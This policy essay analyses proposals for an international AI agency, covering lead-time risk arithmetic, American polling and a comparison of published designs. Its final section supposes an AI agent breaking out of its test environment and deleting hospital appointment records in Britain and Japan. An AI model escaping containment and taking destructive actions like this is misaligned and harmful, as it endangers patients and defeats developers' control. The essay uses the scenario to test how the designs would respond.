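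Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on national income or employment. Severe harm may be more like those effects than like a mathematics score, because it depends on what people let a system do and how well they defend themselves. So forecasts of catastrophe aren't necessarily too low just because forecasts of mathematics scores were.

### The chance of being too late

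Let *h* be the chance that a severe danger arrives in any one year, and *L* the lead time of the body in years. The chance of getting through one year without the danger is 1 − *h*. The chance of getting through *L* years is (1 − *h*)^*L*, so the chance that the danger arrives before the body is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*L*

With *h* = 10% and a lead time of four years, that is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. The table uses lead times from earlier bodies and, for verification, the UN advisers' estimate.

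| Lead time | Where it comes from | *h* = 2% | *h* = 5% | *h* = 10% | *h* = 20% | *h* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Chernobyl conventions | 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 19% |
| 3 years | UN advisers' estimate | 6% | 14% | 27% | 49% | 78% |
| 4 years | Eisenhower's speech to the IAEA, rounded up | 8% | 19% | 34% | 59% | 87% |
| 11 years | Baruch Plan to the IAEA | 20% | 43% | 69% | 91% | Over 99% |

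Governments can also use the formula to work out how long they have, given the chance of being too late that they would accept. If they would accept 20%, they have 11 years at *h* = 2%, about two years at 10% and exactly one year at 20%. A sceptic who recommends patience and an alarmed researcher who recommends an emergency summit could therefore both be reasoning correctly from different estimates of *h*.

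Nobody has measured *h*. The AI Futures Project's forecast is equivalent to a roughly 31–60% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive within a year. But its arrival would not itself be a catastrophe. If, for illustration, one arrival in four brought a severe danger, the chance of that danger within a year would be about 8–15%. Readers who find the forecast or the fraction too high can use a column further to the left.

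The formula also assumes that *h* stays the same every year, which is doubtful if AI is speeding up its own development. If *h* rose from 5% to 10%, 20% and then 40% over four years, a body that took four years to create would be too late 59% of the time, compared with 32% for one that took three years. Saving a year matters much less when *h* is constant at 10%, where it lowers the chance of being too late from 34% to 27%. If there is only an even chance that the danger is real, every figure in the table halves.

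The second main assumption is that the body works perfectly from its first day. The IAEA did not inspect a reactor until 1962, about 16 years after Baruch presented his plan. Counting the years up to that inspection raises the figure from 69% to 81%.

A weak body might also be available sooner than a strong one. At *h* = 10%, a body that immediately halved the yearly danger would leave a 19% chance of disaster over four years, compared with 34% if we waited four years for a body that removed the danger completely. The cumulative chance of disaster would be lower with the weak body for about eight years, and higher after that. This favours starting with modest powers if they reduce the danger, although a body that only held meetings would not change *h*.

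The 4% in the five-month row is the chance that another disaster would have struck before the agreement was ready. It excludes the risk of the first disaster, because the five months began with the Chernobyl explosion. The Chernobyl conventions also depended on an agency that already existed.

Governments or companies could also gain time by lowering *h*. OpenAI did something like this in the summer of 2026, when it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. In August it put extra security restrictions on its Astra model, which might have had critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the affected research fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Those models may have been safer, but restricting one system evidently doesn't slow a company's research by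 the same amount.

### What Americans think about AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compares five American surveys that asked about AI in different ways. It includes only surveys that recruited people at random, and leaves out online panels that anyone can join. All five found more negative views than positive ones. In Gallup's May survey of 3,270 adults, only 9% were positive. The table shows the other four.

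| Pollster | Adults questioned, 2026 | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 in March | 55% expected more harm than good | 34% expected more good |
| Pew | 3,488 in June | 52% were more concerned than excited | 9% were more excited than concerned |
| Annenberg | 1,320 in June and July | 42% expected negative effects on the country | 17% expected positive effects |
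| Ipsos | 2,545 in October | 17% thought AI "extremely bad" for society | 2% thought it "extremely good" |

Quinnipiac asked a more dramatic question in September: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes the 73% total to show that most Americans believe in the risk. That seems a little strong, because a person can be somewhat concerned about an outcome that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely.

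Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of adults held this view (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collected five national polls from 2026 and found that between 55% and 77% said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending on the wording. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises the result of its September poll as a wish to slow development but not stop it, which fits a body that could set limits better than it fits a permanent ban.

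Many people also want government action. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the US government should give priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. That statement is easy to agree with because it doesn't mention any tradeoffs. The Annenberg result is more telling because respondents judged what the government has done. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% said it had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. ScienceBlog adds that 43% of those who expected AI to be very good for the country agreed.

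Chesterman and Hall worried that public concern might fade before anyone used it to build institutions. It hasn't faded so far. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since, through three years of rapid progress, so advocates can't count on better AI to raise it further. Pew's latest survey took place in June, before the Hugging Face breach became public.

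### From worry to an international agency

None of the questions behind these figures mentions a treaty or an international agency. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want Congress to regulate it and still object to foreign inspectors in an American data centre. A useful poll would describe the terms of an agreement, for example by asking whether people would accept inspections of American companies if China accepted the same ones. It would then repeat the question after telling them the agreement might delay new medicines or miss some violations.

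Employees who work on AI asked specifically for an international effort in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but they chose to sign it, so their signatures don't show what their colleagues think. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though some of them might prefer to do this through national law.

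OpenAI has endorsed international rules in milder terms than its leaders used in June. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company that it was "increasingly convinced that compatible international standards will be necessary", but placed them after American legislation and voluntary industry standards. National regulators could develop compatible standards by talking to one another, without a new agency.

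Public support makes an agency easier to defend, but it has not determined American policy. Trump rejected a slowdown in September while most voters wanted one. The AP-NORC poll also found little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI, so neither can assume that worried voters will support its plan. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks either party could gain by convincing people that it has the right approach.

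A formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and therefore support from both parties. Pew found that fairly similar shares of Democrats (56%) and Republicans (49%) were more concerned than excited about AI. The parties differ more on how serious the danger is. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Senators from Republican states could therefore support limits on AI without offending most of their voters, but few of those voters would punish them for refusing.

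People in much of the world are less worried about AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of what AI would do. Gallup calls this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West". Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* also puts Americans among the most pessimistic. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns against applying its findings to other countries than those it covers. An agency that promised only to restrain AI might therefore appeal to voters in Britain or France but have little to offer a government whose citizens mainly want access to AI.

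## Published designs compared

Most published designs offer governments something in return for accepting oversight, such as advanced chips, export markets or access to frontier AI. A government that isn't especially afraid of AI might still join to get them. The designs differ over who would grant these benefits and who could withdraw them.

### Chips, markets and models as rewards

Belfield's plan, finished in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, has four institutions. Three carry out ideas described earlier: national regulators, an International AI Agency that monitors them, and a Secure Chips Agreement that reserves the most advanced chips for countries following the agency's safeguards. The fourth, a partnership of companies, the United States and American allies, would train frontier models in heavily guarded facilities. When Belfield wrote, no AI company met the third of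 RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.

A company's own government would keep the power to stop it. A regulator could halt a training run that broke the rules and penalise both the developer and the data centre. Before a release, it could demand more tests or better safeguards. Belfield compares advance approval of a training run with the permission that rocket launches and some risky biological experiments already need.

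The international agency would grow out of the network of safety institutes. It would start with evaluations of frontier models and try inspecting data centres only in its fifth phase. Belfield thinks building all four institutions may take years or decades. If OpenAI builds its automated researcher around March 2028, inspections could begin well after the systems they were meant to detect have been built.

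*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies more on trade. An international organisation would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The design leaves out military AI, which governments would be least willing to open to outsiders.

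How well an import ban works depends on how much of an outside country's exports its members buy. Suppose a country makes $5 billion a year in profit from exports the ban could affect, and following the common rules would cost it $1 billion. If members buy 60% of those exports, staying outside costs the country $3 billion, so it should join. If they buy 10%, staying outside costs half a billion, so it should refuse. The break-even point is 20%. A few large markets could therefore start the scheme without the rest of the world, but they would have to be willing to turn away American AI products if the United States stayed out, which would hurt their own companies.

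In July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum of governments, independent experts and others. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, assess the capabilities and risks of AI, and reward countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" with access to the technology. Altman thought it could protect against commercial pressure to race. Nobody had settled how to enforce its standards, and analysts writing for the Brookings Institution advised the G7 to accept the industry's help only if the agreement was enforceable.

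OpenAI had floated a similar idea in May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted an American-led body with China as a member. One way to create it would be to connect the US government's testing office with safety institutes abroad. White House officials had already indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

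Access to frontier models is an attractive reward, but it comes from the companies the forum is supposed to govern. If the forum told OpenAI to withdraw a dangerous model, members would lose part of what they joined for. Exclusion would also matter less to a country that could download a Chinese model only months behind.

### Limits on what anyone may build

Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft treaty, discussed earlier as a possible deal between the US and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need monitoring, and owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Members would also stop research that brought superintelligence closer or made compliance harder to verify. They could take steadily tougher measures against a country that continued banned activities, with force as a last resort.

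The ban is strict. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations by Belfield's figures, twenty times the limit. The registration rule is meant to stop developers from evading the ban with small groups of chips. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so they are currently too slow to train a banned model. But if training methods improved sixfold a year, an equally capable model would take only 2.8 × 10^22 operations after two years, and the 16 chips could train it in 50 days. That is a good reason to restrict research as well as hardware, although research is much harder to inspect.

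In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that AI companies agree on how far AI can exceed people's abilities, and raise that limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a shared measure, but they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, dismissed the post as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes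 (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post). That goes slightly too far, because a developer that couldn't demonstrate its safeguards would have to stop. But Altman and Brockman don't name anyone to judge the demonstration, so each company would presumably judge its own.

Anthropic's chief executive would put more of this into law. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation and the steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. SiliconANGLE describes his preferred model as closer to the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose rules are more prescriptive than the standards of Altman's forum.

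### Agencies with narrower powers

The agency Chesterman and Hall propose, described earlier, would develop common tests and share evidence and incident reports. They list no power for it to stop a developer. Governments would join for help with regulation and a say in rules that many of them would otherwise import from abroad. When Altman published his plan for a forum, Chesterman and Hall objected that he hadn't mentioned the UN, where every country has a seat. They also argue that all governments have the same problem, because private companies develop the technology with very little public oversight, and they reject the idea that China is the central obstacle.

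An agency with a narrow mandate could still have some power. In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer (2026) proposes a body led by the European Union and concerned only with catastrophic risks. It would control the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which other software sends requests to an AI model. Licensed APIs might have their own internet domain, .aiapi, under the organisation that oversees web addresses. Controlling this technical bottleneck could avoid some of the weakness of international law, because the body wouldn't need to coerce states. However, people can run downloaded models without a company's API, and developers can use their own models internally without selling access.

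In support of an international body, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, point out that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases (Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*). But those precedents differ greatly in strength, since nuclear inspectors have far more power than the World Health Organization.

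The table compares the six main designs.

| Design | First members | Main powers | What sets them in motion | Benefit of joining | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four institutions | The US and its allies, then other certified states | National regulators halt runs; an agency monitors the regulators | A training run above a compute threshold | Advanced chips | Loss of chip imports |
| Certified countries | States that adopt common rules | Certifying each country's regulation | A country's failure to meet the standard | Members' markets | Import bans, possibly no chips |
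| US-led forum | Governments and experts, led by the US | Setting standards and assessing AI | Left open | Frontier AI | No access |
| Capability limits | AI companies | Holding back more capable models | A model's arrival at a threshold | Rivals hold back too | None named |
| Draft treaty | The US and China, then others | Banning large runs and some research | A run or group of chips above a fixed size | Protection from a rival's superintelligence | Tougher and tougher measures, finally force |
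| Advisory agency | Willing middle powers | Common tests and shared evidence | Regular work and incident reports | Help with regulation and a say in the rules | None named |

The designs also differ in when they would begin. Scher and colleagues thought their treaty could technically have worked if governments had adopted it in 2025, but saw no political will for it. Chesterman and Hall want a blueprint as the next step after the UN's first Global Dialogue. Belfield thinks the first steps have already been taken, since safety institutes and chip export controls exist.

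The published designs cover voting and funding in less detail. Chesterman and Hall give neither a voting rule nor a budget. An agency like theirs might cost little more than Harris and Deb's interim institution. Belfield's partnership would cost far more. He estimates that training the largest models of 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, and the governments and companies that paid would expect to control the result.

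### One body or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives the standard account of this dispute. A single body has more political weight, and a poor country can more easily send capable people to one set of meetings than to six. A single body also makes "forum shopping" harder, where states or companies take their case to the most lenient institution. But a central body is slow to set up and slow to change, and it may have to weaken its rules to attract every state. The paper concludes that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than living with scattered institutions.

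Chesterman and Hall count fragmentation among the main problems their agency should solve. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, a Yale journal article, instead warns that the UN might create a very broad agency with no specific job. Bayer's answer is a "minimalist but enforceable" institution. These views can be reconciled, because an agency could be the only one in its field and still have a short list of tasks.

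The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several overlapping institutions would emerge whatever anyone designed. The prediction has been right so far, since six international bodies already exist.

The number of bodies may matter less than how they depend on one another. Suppose three institutions each independently do their job 80% of the time. If a regulator must notice a breach, an agency must confirm it and exporters must then stop selling chips, all three steps succeed only 51% of the time. If any of the three could stop the breach alone, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. Belfield's chip penalty works like the first arrangement, although the national regulators in his design could also act without waiting for the agency. Separate bodies that can each act alone protect better against failure, but they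 are also more likely to stop harmless work by mistake, because any one of them could do it.

### Who should join first

The advantage of starting with the United States and China is that most leading developers are there, so a rule that both governments enforced at home would bind those companies from the first day. Chesterman and Hall's coalition, by contrast, could write an excellent test that no frontier developer had to take. But the two governments may never agree, which is why Chesterman and Hall would begin without them.

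Emrys Schoemaker argues in The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) that American, Chinese and UN-led models compete for countries that lack the resources to shape any of them, and that these countries are under pressure to align with a bloc. Schoemaker recommends regional cooperation. That could give small countries more collective bargaining power in a large body, but it wouldn't give them authority over a developer in California.

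Middle powers may be more useful as witnesses than as founders. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a 2026 essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, compares the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will leave to chase a hare.

The two-state game described earlier becomes a stag hunt when the lone racer's payoff is 2.5. Let *q* be government A's confidence that B will hold back. A expects 3*q* from holding back and 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so it should hold back only when *q* is above 80%. Two governments that both wanted restraint would therefore still race if each were only 70% sure that the other would hold back.

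Landemore and Tang conclude that both sides need verification and a witness they both believe. They doubt that testers engaged by a company and using its own definition of unacceptable risk could reassure a rival government. A forum led by Washington would also struggle to reassure Beijing. Inspectors from Singapore or Switzerland might do better if the United States and China made the deal and an agency with wider membership supplied the staff. But if a side that races alone still expects 5, a trusted witness isn't enough without a penalty.

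### Speed, legitimacy and a citizens' assembly

A few governments or companies can agree quickly, but then a few people decide for everyone. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that executives and officials are already making such choices in private, without having to answer to voters. Austin wants any new system to be at least representative, transparent and accountable. Chesterman and Hall's coalition could move somewhat faster because it would start work without waiting for unanimity, and it would gain legitimacy as it grew.

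Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, has a more elaborate plan for getting both. She is a political theorist at Yale who designs citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, study a question and make recommendations. Her plan has three stages:

- AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models then turn the answers into a draft statement within months.
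- Participants discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as moderators, and correct it.
- Countries hold citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible. A global assembly then uses the results to ratify, amend or replace the statement. The UN would be its natural convener.

If AI advances too fast for the later stages, the world would at least have the draft. Consulting large numbers of people across many countries looks technically feasible. In 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week, and in 2022 Meta ran online deliberations with almost 6,500 people in 32 countries. But the rest of the process is harder. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of gathering public views, and Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support.

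The first stage also relies on the companies to ask the questions and on their models to summarise the answers. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation which found that AI models often hold more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. She suggests having several models debate one another and reporting results by region so that real disagreements stay visible. She accepts that the draft would have limited legitimacy.

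The finished statement wouldn't be binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. States that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential chip supplies. Only governments that controlled the research and the chips could impose those penalties, so the assembly would need something like Belfield's agreement beside it. A norm that gains force over decades, as the declaration did, is better suited to the long-term question of what AI is for than to dealing with a dangerous system due in two years.

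### Company influence and concentrated power

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they regulate, which political scientists call capture. AI companies are well placed to capture a regulator because they own the models, employ most of the experts and now propose the institutions. Chesterman and Hall noticed that Altman wrote casually about joining G7 leaders at a summit in France. They want companies to be part of the conversation, "but not owners of it".

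Excluding the companies also has drawbacks. They know the most about frontier systems, and an agency that never consulted them might demand tests that no longer measured anything. Bayer would give states, industry, researchers and civil society equal representation, and rely on transparency and institutional checks to prevent capture. The companies' power to block decisions would depend largely on the voting rule. If each group had a quarter of the votes and a decision needed two-thirds, companies voting together could block it with slightly more than a third of one other group's votes, perhaps those of researchers whose work they fund. If a decision needed only a simple majority, they would need all of another group's votes just to force a tie. Alternatively, companies could be allowed to speak, submit evidence and appeal, but not vote.

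A body strong enough to control developers could itself become dangerous. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders thought that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need some of that surveillance, since it covers groups of chips small enough to fit in an office and restricts what scientists may study. Its supporters can reply that an uncontrollable AI, or one company or country in sole control of superintelligence, would be a far worse concentration of power than an inspectorate.

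Belfield's partnership raises the danger more directly, because it would gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. He argues that costs will soon exclude all but the richest companies and states anyway, and that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than a corporate or purely national one. It would also leave fewer teams racing one another, which lowers the risk in most versions of the race model. In their November post, Altman and Brockman instead credited competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power (OpenAI). OpenAI has a financial interest in private companies being allowed to keep competing, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

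The hardest objection to answer seems to be that the United States, as the partnership's leader, would have the most influence over chip exports, lead the project that built the most advanced AI, and help run the agency that judged other countries. China could reasonably see this as a new Baruch Plan. Belfield plans for agreements with adversaries, but only in the partnership's last phase, after it has taken over the other projects. Separating the three roles would reduce the danger. For example, members of the AI project could have no vote on certification, and inspectors could come from countries outside the project.

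### One incident under two designs

Suppose a company in the United States is training an AI agent. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, the agent breaks out of its test environment and deletes appointment records at hospitals in Britain and Japan. The table shows what would happen under Chesterman and Hall's agency and under Belfield's four institutions, assuming each is operating. In this example, Britain and Japan belong to all of these bodies, while the United States belongs to Belfield's institutions but has not yet joined Chesterman and Hall's agency. The times are illustrative.

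| Time | Advisory agency | Four institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | Britain's AI institute sends the agency a report in the common format | Britain sends its report to the American regulator, which already has a record of the training run |
| Hour 12 | The agency alerts its members, and Japan recognises the same attack. The agency asks the company for its records | The regulator finds that the run has broken its safety conditions and orders the company to halt it |
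| Day 3 | Britain and Japan can restrict the company's products under their own laws. Training may continue | Auditors study data centre usage reports for signs that the company has moved the run elsewhere |
| Week 3 | Experts publish what they can establish about the cause | The international agency examines whether the American regulator did its job |
| Week 8 | Members agree on a new test for agents, and each decides whether to require it | If American regulation no longer meets the standard, the country should lose its right to import advanced chips |

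On the first day, the advisory agency connects two attacks that might have looked like separate crimes, and its alert may save hospitals in a third country. After that, it depends on other people's consent. The company can withhold its records, and only the US government can stop the training. The agency's members can't change this by vote, so the US has a veto over stopping the training even though it isn't a member.

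Under Belfield's plan, one US official could quickly stop a dangerous training run, but could also decide not to, perhaps because a Chinese rival was close behind. Britain and Japan would have to wait for the international agency, which reviews the US regulator's work but has no power of its own over the training run.

The last penalty is weak in this case. American companies design most of the advanced chips, and Taiwan, which makes many of them, depends on the United States for its security. The Taiwanese government would therefore take a serious risk by stopping deliveries. Even if it did, the developer would keep the chips it already had. A developer with a million chips that expected 30,000 more each month would have about 6% fewer than planned after two months.

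The chip penalty would work best against a country that had no frontier chip industry and wanted to build large data centres. It would put little extra pressure on China, which already faces American chip restrictions.

A citizens' assembly couldn't handle the first week under either design. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that diagnosing an incident takes specialised knowledge, that sharing technical details with an assembly could create new dangers, and that an emergency often needs a swift response. It also argues that assemblies are well able to develop norms about safety and responsibility. By week eight there would be such questions to settle, including whether the company should pay the hospitals and how low the risk to patients must be before it may train the agent again.
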